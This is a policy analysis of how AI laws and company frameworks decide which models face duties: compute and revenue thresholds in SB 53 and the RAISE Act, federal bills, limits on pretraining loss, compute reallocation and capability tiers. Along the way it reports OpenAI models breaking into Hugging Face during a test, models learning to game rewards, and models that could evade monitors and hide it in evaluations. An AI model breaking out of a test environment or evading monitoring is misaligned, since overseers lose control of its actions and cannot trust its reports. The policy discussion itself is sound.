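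OpenAI removed persuasion as a category from its safety framework. The original framework treated a model as Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest, but Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the April 2025 revision no longer treated mass manipulation this way. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, which the newsletter article *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* calls entirely unpersuasive. Google DeepMind has a critical level for harmful manipulation, which it labels exploratory. A model that could systematically change people's beliefs in important matters, and cause severe harm by doing so, would therefore lead to a safety case at Google DeepMind but might cross no threshold at OpenAI.

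Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to adjust an alert threshold during an assessment if a model reaches it but the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that its risks are acceptable. This is sensible if the threshold was badly set, but otherwise it gives the company an easy way to avoid acting on the alert. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new tracked levels but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic of OpenAI finds the new structure clearer but the required level of assurance so vague that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

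Companies need some freedom to revise thresholds they wrote before anyone understood the technology. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in under three years, and several changes made it more precise. In April 2026, for example, it clarified that "doubling" referred to the pace of AI progress and not to the productivity of its researchers, which could double without doubling progress. The objection is to who approves the changes. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose them, and the board approves them after consulting a trust the company set up to oversee its mission. Anthropic itself thinks its industry-wide recommendations would work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and decided which of them must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

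## California, New York and Illinois: computing power and company size as the trigger

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) imposes safety framework duties on AI developers based on their revenue and the number of operations used to train a model. Large developers such as Anthropic can still change their frameworks, but they must publish any materially changed version and their reasons within 30 days. The framework must also explain which capability thresholds the company uses. The company chooses these thresholds, which may form several tiers.

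New York and Illinois have since passed laws similar to California's. John Bailey compares the three in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. All three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, and Bailey considers this the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### One definition in three states

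| Law | Training compute | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Safety framework, transparency, incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Safety framework, transparency, incident reports | Enacted in 2026 |

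California regulates two groups of developers. Any company that trains a model above the compute threshold is a "frontier developer". It must publish a report when it releases such a model and tell the state about serious incidents, and it may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. If its annual revenue is also above $500 million, it is a "large frontier developer" and must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. Legislators raised the revenue threshold and dropped independent audits that would have been required from 2030 to meet opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill.

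New York's deadline for incident reports is the clearest difference between its law and California's, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out. New York's rules will apply to model makers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*.

California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers, so smaller frontier developers have duties but face no fine for breaching them. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's act in December 2025, her office announced a new supervisory office in the state's Department of Financial Services and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

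The states count more than the original training run toward a model's compute. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California also includes compute from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. If a company uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations on the original run and 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ exceeds the threshold, although neither stage would alone.

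New York's RAISE Act originally had a more complicated definition. According to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, the act applied only if the compute had cost at least $100 million, and it also covered distilled models. In March 2026 legislators removed both provisions and adopted California's wording. This gave companies a single definition across the states, but it removed New York's only provision addressing distillation, a well-known way to make a capable model cheaply.

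### Why legislators count operations

Like the EU's rule, SB 53 can apply before there is a finished model to test. It covers a developer as soon as the developer starts a training run intended to exceed the threshold.

Compute on this scale is also hard to hide. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that speed during training. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would need

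10²⁶ / (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds

or about 29 days. A government can find out about a building with 100,000 chips in it from sales records or electricity bills, even if the company says nothing.

At an illustrative rent of $2 per chip-hour, a run this large would cost about $139 million, which a small start-up can rarely afford. An analysis published by the California Legislature quotes the sponsor of SB 53 as saying that the bill applies only to companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on the most advanced models.

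Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the fullest case for compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that it tracks capability and cost, and that companies can't easily reduce it without making the model worse. They wanted regulators to use it as a first filter to pick out models for closer study, not to decide what safeguards a model needs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study behind SB 53, also favored combining compute with other measures.

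In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It also set a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning a covered model. Newsom objected that the bill regulated models based on cost and computation instead of their actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses the 10²⁶ threshold.

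The bills' requirements help explain the change. SB 1047 would have made developers take precautions and be able to shut their models down, while SB 53 mostly requires them to explain their practices. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence, because legislators who act too early may lock in bad rules and those who wait may leave the public exposed. If the trigger in such a law is wrong, developers file unnecessary reports on harmless models, or the state misses information about dangerous ones. The same mistake would do much more harm in a law that could stop a release.

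### Claude models below the line

A disclosure by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the second mistake look more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he writes that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations and that outside estimates of their compute have typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that many of the models took "considerably less" and that the figures include reinforcement learning. So even California's broad way of counting doesn't bring these models over the threshold.

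Anthropic almost certainly remains covered. A company is a frontier developer if it has ever trained one model above the threshold, and Kaplan's statement is only about "most" models. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have exceeded the threshold. Anthropic's revenue is also far above $500 million. It must therefore publish a framework, protect whistleblowers, and not mislead the public about how it follows the framework.

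The duties at risk are those that apply to a particular model. SB 53 requires a report on each new frontier model at release, reports of incidents involving frontier models, and a framework that covers them. If a Claude model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, Anthropic could release it without the report that the law requires for a larger and perhaps weaker model. The public may have lost little so far, because Anthropic promises in its own policy to publish risk reports regardless of this threshold. But that promise is voluntary, and Anthropic has already withdrawn one important commitment.

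A company that stays below the threshold has none of these duties, even if its models are as capable as Anthropic's. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

Kaplan's remark about outside estimates also weakens the claim that outsiders can check compute. Someone who can see a data centre still can't easily tell which models its chips trained or how many runs failed. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI forecast of roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If analysts have been overestimating the compute behind well-known models, such forecasts may also be too high. A regulator would need the company's training records to be confident about which side of the threshold a borderline model falls on.

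Even when a developer exceeds the threshold, the state may not learn of an accident. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, OpenAI had reduced or disabled the models' usual safety restrictions for that test. SB 53 treats loss of control of a model as a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is injured. A separate provision covers models that deceive their developers, but it might not apply to a break-in during a test. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that state laws may be poorly equipped for such events. Lowering the compute threshold would not solve this problem, because the gap is in the definition of an incident.

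### What happens to a fixed number when training gets cheaper

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. If an ability needs 10²⁶ operations today, then after *n* years it needs

*C*(*n*) = 10²⁶ / 6ⁿ

The last column of the table uses the same imaginary chips as before and keeps the run at 29 days.

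| Years later | Operations needed | Chips needed | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 100,000 | $139 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 17,000 | $23 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2,800 | $4 million |

After about 15 months, the ability would need less than 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. This result depends heavily on the rate of improvement. With a threefold gain each year, the ability would still need 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations after two years. The estimate is also an average over many benchmarks, so the computing power needed for a rare skill, such as designing a pathogen, could fall more slowly or faster.

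If the computing power needed for a particular ability falls sixfold each year, legislators would have to lower the threshold just as fast to keep covering that ability, which would bring in more and more developers. To cover only the newest and largest models, they would have to raise the threshold as companies build bigger clusters, and the law would then miss older abilities that are just as dangerous as before. Legislators have to decide whether the threshold is meant to mark a level of danger or to identify the most advanced models, and SB 53 does not specify which. A draft let the Attorney General adjust the bill's scope, but Maldonado notes that the final law requires only an annual reassessment.

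Distillation speeds this up for anyone with access to a better model. The state laws count the compute used to modify a model, but a distilled model is normally a new one, so the compute used to train the original probably does not count.

The computing power a model uses when it answers raises a different problem. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the limit on an AI agent's compute changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. Modest limits had already led the institute's testers to underestimate models on hacking tasks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's index rose almost twice as fast in the latest two years studied as in the previous two. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at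 length before answering.

One proposed remedy is to add this compute to the total, but the arithmetic is discouraging. A model with 200 billion parameters needs about 4 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes. If it works through 100 million tokens on one very long task, it uses

4 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations

which is one 2.5-millionth of the threshold. The extra thinking may make the difference between failing and succeeding at a cyberattack, yet it would vanish in the total. Adding up the answers given to all users would produce a large number, but that number would mostly measure how popular the model is.

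### Keeping compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept most of this, because they never meant compute to settle how dangerous a model is. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a newsletter article from shortly after Newsom's veto, proposes a two-stage system. Developers would test every model above a compute threshold for dangerous abilities, and regulators would restrict a model only if the test results justified it.

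The article's best argument for keeping compute as a trigger is that if a law relied on capability alone, somebody would have to run expensive tests on every new model to find out whether the law applied to it. Large companies could pay for this, but many start-ups could not, and most of the tests would be on models that nobody expected to be dangerous. Other filters also have flaws. A model's number of users, for example, is known only after release, when people who would misuse a dangerous ability may already have access to it.

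The article assumed that the models trained with the most compute would be the most capable. That was reasonable given the evidence in 2024, but Kaplan says that some Claude models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations advanced the frontier. A filter that misses such models fails to catch new dangers when they first appear, which is what its supporters intended it to do.

Transformer suggests also testing any model whose abilities are similar to those of models at the compute threshold, as versions of SB 1047 proposed. The article calls this "a bit of a fudge". It is close to what the EU does when it designates a model below 10²⁵ operations, and it would cover the Claude models in question. A regulator could use ordinary benchmark scores to find such models and keep the expensive tests for the ones that score well. Compute would then be one of two triggers for the law, which seems better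 than making it the only one.

### Dropping compute

In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in Hyperdimensional in 2024, policy analyst Dean Ball argued that compute thresholds work against the industry's incentives. American law regulates banks more strictly as they grow, and although this distorts some decisions, banks generally still want to grow. AI developers already want to use less compute because it costs money, and a compute threshold gives them another reason to do so. Ball's example was a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4, then a year old, with about one-eighteenth as many parameters.

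Ball thought legislators would have to choose between two bad options. If they raised the threshold with the frontier, the law would cover only the largest companies, which already tested their models, while smaller ones soon reached the same abilities. If they left the threshold unchanged, the law would eventually cover much of the industry. Ball preferred amending existing law and setting voluntary standards for testing, though he was willing to keep reporting requirements for the largest training runs. SB 53 is close to such a requirement, so his argument counts more against a law that would restrict models than against SB 53.

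Ball's argument about large companies has held up less well. Ball relied on them to take safety seriously without a law, and noted that advanced systems had caused no obvious harm. Two years later, OpenAI's models had broken into another company's servers during a test.

Maldonado would keep a special category for frontier models but define it by capability. Congress would direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on the abilities that matter for catastrophic risks, and to update it regularly. Other laws, which depend on how people use a system, would continue to cover harms such as discrimination and surveillance. A dangerous model would not escape regulation because others had overtaken it, as it could under the EU's moving standard. But Maldonado does not explain who would test the models before anyone knew whether the law applied to them. Without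 an easy way to choose which models to test, the proposal is open to Transformer's objection.

### Regulating the company instead

By June 2025 Ball had a different proposal. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by Carnegie, he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested placing duties on the company and choosing companies by something like their annual spending on AI research and development. (Ball later joined the advisory group for Carnegie's study of SB 53, and now works at OpenAI.)

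Many of the risks come from what happens inside a company over time, so rules for individual models don't suit them well. An employee may steal the weights, or the company may use an unreleased model to speed up its research. Developers also update their models so often that it can be hard to say when one ends and the next begins. If California's duties covered everything a large developer built, Kaplan's disclosure would make no legal difference, because Anthropic would have to file the same reports for a Claude model of any size. Auditors can also check a company's spending far more easily than repeat a test of its models.

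How a law measures company size affects which labs it covers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, describes a loophole in an earlier federal draft that considered only revenue. A lab with billions from investors but no products to sell could train frontier models without having any obligations under the draft. In California, such a lab would at least have to report incidents once it crossed the compute threshold, but it would not need a safety framework. A threshold based on spending would close this gap.

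Limiting rules to large companies is also a common response to the fear that a low compute threshold would burden start-ups. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked a federal draft that he said Anthropic had written. The draft would have classed models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. Sacks warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

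Sacks has a point about the number, because a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million at the prices used above, which many start-ups can already raise, and hardware keeps getting cheaper. But the existing threshold of 10²⁶ operations now misses most of Anthropic's models. A rule that applied only to developers above both 10²⁵ operations and a high level of spending would meet much of his objection and cover more of the models that worry legislators. Anthropic's public recommendation of June 2026 already limits the lower threshold to large developers.

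Neither computing power nor company size works well as a trigger once an ability has spread. In the table above, an ability that costs $139 million to create costs $4 million two years later. A developer with $4 million to spend is not large by any definition in these laws, and its training run is far below every threshold. This problem is outside the intended scope of Transformer's article, which is about how to notice a dangerous ability when it first appears. To control the ability after that, a law would have to require testing of small developers' models or restrict what people do with them.

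California may soon change its approach. In September 2026, Newsom signed laws to certify independent organisations that assess AI models and to register AI auditors. Two months later, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that the state set baseline standards for "all AI companies", require independent testing throughout a model's life, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. Read literally, the first recommendation would need no compute threshold, so a two-person start-up would have to meet the same minimum standards as OpenAI. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

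## Proposals for binding limits on capability

A California developer that has published its framework and filed its reports may train a model of any capability. In late 2026, members of Congress proposed powers to stop or slow developers, and senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic debated limits that companies might adopt together. These proposals need a trigger that can justify barring a company from building a model.

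### Three bills in Congress

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026. The next day Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Representative Lori Trahan has also revised the FRONTIER Act, first introduced in July. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found the same structure in all three: a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

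| Bill | What it covers | Who tests | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier models, including those a company uses only internally | Government evaluators inside the companies | Block a release, order an emergency halt, limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models, before release | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that every release needs |
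| FRONTIER Act | Frontier models; the July text gave larger developers more duties | Independent verification organisations | Block a dangerous model, though the bill sets no binding safety standards |

The July version of FRONTIER based a developer's level of oversight on company size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* traces this version to a 269-page discussion draft. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* reports that the draft would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo twice-yearly audits. Smaller developers would only have had to publish a report with each release, disclose serious incidents within 15 days and avoid knowingly false statements. This resembles the two-stage system that Transformer proposed in 2024, but with company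 size instead of compute as the first filter. A model's capabilities matter mainly at the second stage, when somebody decides whether it is too dangerous.

MONITOR differs from the other two bills in what happens when a test is inconclusive. A model that nobody can clear stays unreleased if release requires approval, but the developer can release it if the government only has a power to block and no official uses that power. OpenAI faced such uncertainty with Astra, when it could not rule out that the model had reached its highest cyber threshold. Under a licensing system, the developer bears the consequences of this uncertainty, which is safer but gives the testers a great deal of power over the industry. Hashim and colleagues think that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. They also report that the White House's task force on superintelligence has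 given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October, would create only a narrow power to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash*, reports that critics thought this would make dangerous models harder to stop. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI objected that the draft did not require evaluators to hold a licence, so he expected them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

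Anthropic's draft sets a risk threshold that is hard to meet because the risk must be "imminent". A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon poses no imminent risk until a novice with that aim gets access to it. By then the company may have published the weights. A capability threshold would let the government act earlier, without having to identify such a person. Anthropic called the draft's provisions on state laws "not precise enough" and agreed to rewrite them.

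### Limiting the speed of progress

The SAFE AI Act goes further than the other bills. It would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to developing frontier models. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

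A limit on how fast capability may grow gives testers, companies and the public more time at each level. Unlike a capability threshold, it does not permanently forbid any particular ability. But a regulator can enforce it only with a measure of capability whose units mean the same thing from year to year. A threshold such as "can help a novice make a biological weapon" doesn't require such a scale, because the regulator only has to determine whether a model has that ability.

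The regulator would also have to decide whose progress to limit. If each company may improve its own best model by a fixed amount a year, a company in second place can never legally catch up with the leader. If the limit applies only to the best model in the country, other companies can advance as fast as they like until they match it. The second version seems better for competition, but rivals could catch up with the leader while it waited.

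Timing is a more immediate weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. On METR's chart, the length of task that models can complete has recently doubled about every four months. If that continued for 18 months, it would grow by a factor of

2^(18/4) ≈ 23

before CAISI could set its first limit. The sponsors present the emergency power as a narrow one. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs as saying it is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That leaves a gap for models that are improving quickly but have not yet become an emergency.

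### A limit on how well a model predicts text

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested one possible scale in November 2026. Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token. They then measure how well it predicts text that they kept out of the training data. For a text of *N* tokens, the pretraining loss is

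*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(*xᵢ*)

where *p*(*xᵢ*) is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token after seeing those before it. A lower loss means better prediction. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Researchers also use perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power *L*. In this example the perplexity is 2, as if the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

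OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in a little over seven weeks as it used to in a year.

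Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Because lower loss is better, the limit would be a minimum loss. For example, companies might agree not to train a model with a loss below 0.7 until their monitors could catch nearly all attempts at sabotage in a standard test. The company safety frameworks also tie capability to safeguards, but each company chooses its own threshold.

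*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging that publishing the figures gave OpenAI's competitors a clearer picture of its progress. Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this disadvantage.

Loss has advantages as a measure. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that benchmarks stop being informative once models solve nearly every task, whereas loss has tracked progress well through several generations of models. Kaplan of Anthropic adds that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

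A limit on loss also avoids the main fault of compute thresholds, because it treats equally good models alike no matter how little computing power they used. Tenobrus of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, was unsure that perplexity was the right measure for slowing AI down, but thought it was much better than compute because it avoids this fault.

It is hard to say where the limit should be. Some text is unpredictable, so no model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows how low the loss can go. Pachocki listed this unknown floor among the problems with the idea. It is also unclear what a given loss means for safety. A tester can explain why a model that breaks into well-defended networks needs better safeguards, but nobody can yet explain why a model with a loss of 0.7 needs them and one with a loss of 0.75 doesn't.

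### Two models that a loss limit would put in the wrong order

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections to using loss as a limit. His main objection is that loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward it for solving problems, writing working code or behaving well. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives figures for several models, with their scores on a general capability index called AECI.

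| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have had to stop GPT-4.5 but could have released o3, which is clearly more capable. Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss fell by only about 0.002, roughly a month's progress at OpenAI's former rate, while the index rose by 22 points. Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

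Supporters of a limit on pre-training perplexity can argue that reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model and probably achieves more with a better one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, are unsure how much a better pretrained model helps. They think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could most likely help build more capable ones without breaking the limit.

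Kaplan also objects that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier way to make models more capable. It rewards a model for results, and the model can learn to obtain the reward in ways its developer did not want. A limit meant to allow more time for safety research could therefore lead developers to build models that are harder to trust.

### Making a good model look bad

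Kaplan's remaining objection is that a company can change a model's measured loss through the way it trains the model or formats the test. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, and so gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test text makes the model's loss infinite. The model could be extremely capable and still never come near the limit.

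An auditor would notice this trick immediately, but subtler versions may be harder to find. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model briefly to see whether its loss drops. This is elicitation again, and it has much the same problem as testing for dangerous skills, because the company benefits from a poor result.

Some changes would be hard to classify even with an honest company. A developer might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or divide text into tokens differently. Suppose it moves from tokens with an average of four characters to tokens with an average of five. If the model predicts the text exactly as well as before, a loss of 0.80 per token becomes

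0.80 × 5/4 = 1.00

with no change in ability. Measuring the loss per character would solve this particular problem, but each new training method could create another.

Companies are hard to compare for now because each measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can only compare how fast the figures fall. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared test. Leaks of the test text would also be less of a worry than usual, because a company that trained on it would lower its own loss and move closer to the limit.

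A limit on finished models would also not restrict research. Companies could keep finding better training methods and save them for later, and spies or departing employees could take those methods to a competitor. Capabilities might jump if the limit ended or one company broke it. People who study AI policy call this stored-up progress an overhang. Lorica reports that Anthropic has the same concern.

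Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They argue that an overhang makes a delay harmful only if the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the time gained, and that developers could lift a limit gradually. They also think companies could amend a flawed standard more easily than write a new one from scratch. This seems right for a voluntary agreement that its members can revise within weeks, but it is much less persuasive for a statute, because legislators may take years to correct a badly chosen number.

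Kaplan would rather combine several measures: a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data on these with OpenAI and others. The measure of evasion is closest to what people fear, but a model good at evading monitors might also be good at hiding this in a test. The measure of research speed addresses Kaplan's main aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight. But METR had trouble judging the pace of research at Anthropic, which suggests that this measure would be the hardest of the three to turn into a limit.

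### Limiting the work instead of the model

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit the inputs used to develop a model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how this might work. A company would divide its computing power between work that makes models more capable and everything else, such as answering customers' requests. It would agree to reduce the share spent on capabilities. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes up 51%.

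Companies would first log every job their chips run, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. AI and human reviewers would label each job, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. The scheme depends on these labels, so someone would have to define what counts as capabilities work.

Dean and Larsen count a job as capability work if it makes models even slightly more capable, whether or not it also makes them safer. The category covers experiments on algorithms, training more capable models, producing or filtering training data, and running AI models internally to help with any of this. They concede that the category is hard to define crisply and has many edge cases. They think the exact wording matters little as long as a company cannot make large gains in capability through work it has put in another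 category.

Data filtering shows why it is hard to define capabilities work. Moonshot's filter made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking, but the same kind of software can remove spam and duplicate pages, which makes a model better at nearly everything. A company might run both filters in one job. Under Dean and Larsen's broad definition, the whole job would count as capabilities work, even if the company ran it to make the model worse at hacking.

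Once a company has a fixed budget for capabilities work, its teams have a reason to describe their projects as something else. A researcher who finds a way to make a model reason more clearly can honestly say that clearer reasoning is easier to monitor. Dean and Larsen warn that such mislabelling can happen without anyone intending to deceive. They propose that companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing power it uses.

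If a fraction *f* of the computing power in that category is mislabelled, the chance that at least one such project appears among the 30 is roughly

1 − (1 − *f*)³⁰

The chance that the sample includes a mislabelled project is 96% if a tenth of the computing power is mislabelled, but only 26% if a hundredth is. The sample would probably expose a company that hid a large programme, but it would often miss a small one. The calculation assumes that a reader can recognise a mislabelled project from its description, which is optimistic when the company wrote the description. Dean and Larsen think further auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to cheat.

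The broad definition they prefer makes cheating harder, but it has a potentially serious drawback. Safety research often makes models more useful as well, so much of it would have to compete for the same 20%. A company that had just lost most of its capabilities budget would be tempted to cut the projects that improve capability least, and those might be the ones that improve safety most. A regulator could set aside a separate allowance for mixed projects, but that would bring back the incentive to relabel projects.

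Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include these figures in the frameworks they publish under California's SB 53. They want the figures moved soon to documents that carry stronger penalties for false statements, such as financial reports. This would probably do more than refining the definition, because executives who personally face penalties tend to check what their staff have written.

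### Tiers for autonomy, generality and intelligence

The physicist Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes sorting AI systems by three broad properties instead of single skills. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out long, complex tasks without much human oversight, or if people could easily adapt it to do so. It is strong in generality if it can handle a wide range of tasks, including some it was not specifically trained for. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best.

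| Tier | System | Duties before training | Duties before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | None | None |
| 1 | Strong in one | None | Depend on risk and use, and may include a safety case |
| 2 | Strong in two | Register with the national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Get a safety and security plan approved | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, and features such as a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |
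| 4 | Trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, or using more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second when it runs | Banned until countries agree to lift the limit | Banned until countries agree to lift the limit |

Aguirre argues that people can control a system more easily if it lacks at least one of the three properties. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins may be better than any biologist at that task, but it has no other skills and takes no actions. A self-driving car acts on its own but only drives. A system with all three properties could replace people in most kinds of work and pursue plans that its users do not understand. Such a system is what people usually mean by artificial general intelligence.

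The scheme fits on one page, like the Future of Privacy Forum's scale for face recognition, and has a similar weakness. It counts a system's properties and ignores its purpose. Suppose a company trains a model that can design dangerous viruses better than any expert but can do nothing else. The model would fall in tier 1, so the company would have no duties before training it. The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would handle this model better because their thresholds specify the dangerous task.

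Autonomy is also easy to add after training. A chatbot with expert knowledge of many subjects would be in tier 2, but if a customer connects it to a program such as Claude Code, the combination belongs in tier 3. Aguirre's definition covers this case by including systems that people could easily adapt. Because such programs have become common, however, the definition probably puts every expert chatbot in tier 3. Tier 2 would then contain few general-purpose models, and the strongest models of 2026 would presumably all be in tier 3.

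The ban in tier 4 is based on computing power rather than the three properties because it has to apply before there is a model to grade. But the threshold may be too high to stop the systems Aguirre is worried about. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so training compute would have to rise at least tenfold before the ban applied to them. Until then, limits on these models would depend on how strictly national authorities judged the safety cases for tier 3.

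### Defining superintelligence in order to ban it

According to *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026), Senator Bernie Sanders has a bill that would ban artificial superintelligence outright. The bill had little prospect of passing when the Associated Press interviewed members of both parties in September. Senator Mark Warner told the agency, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

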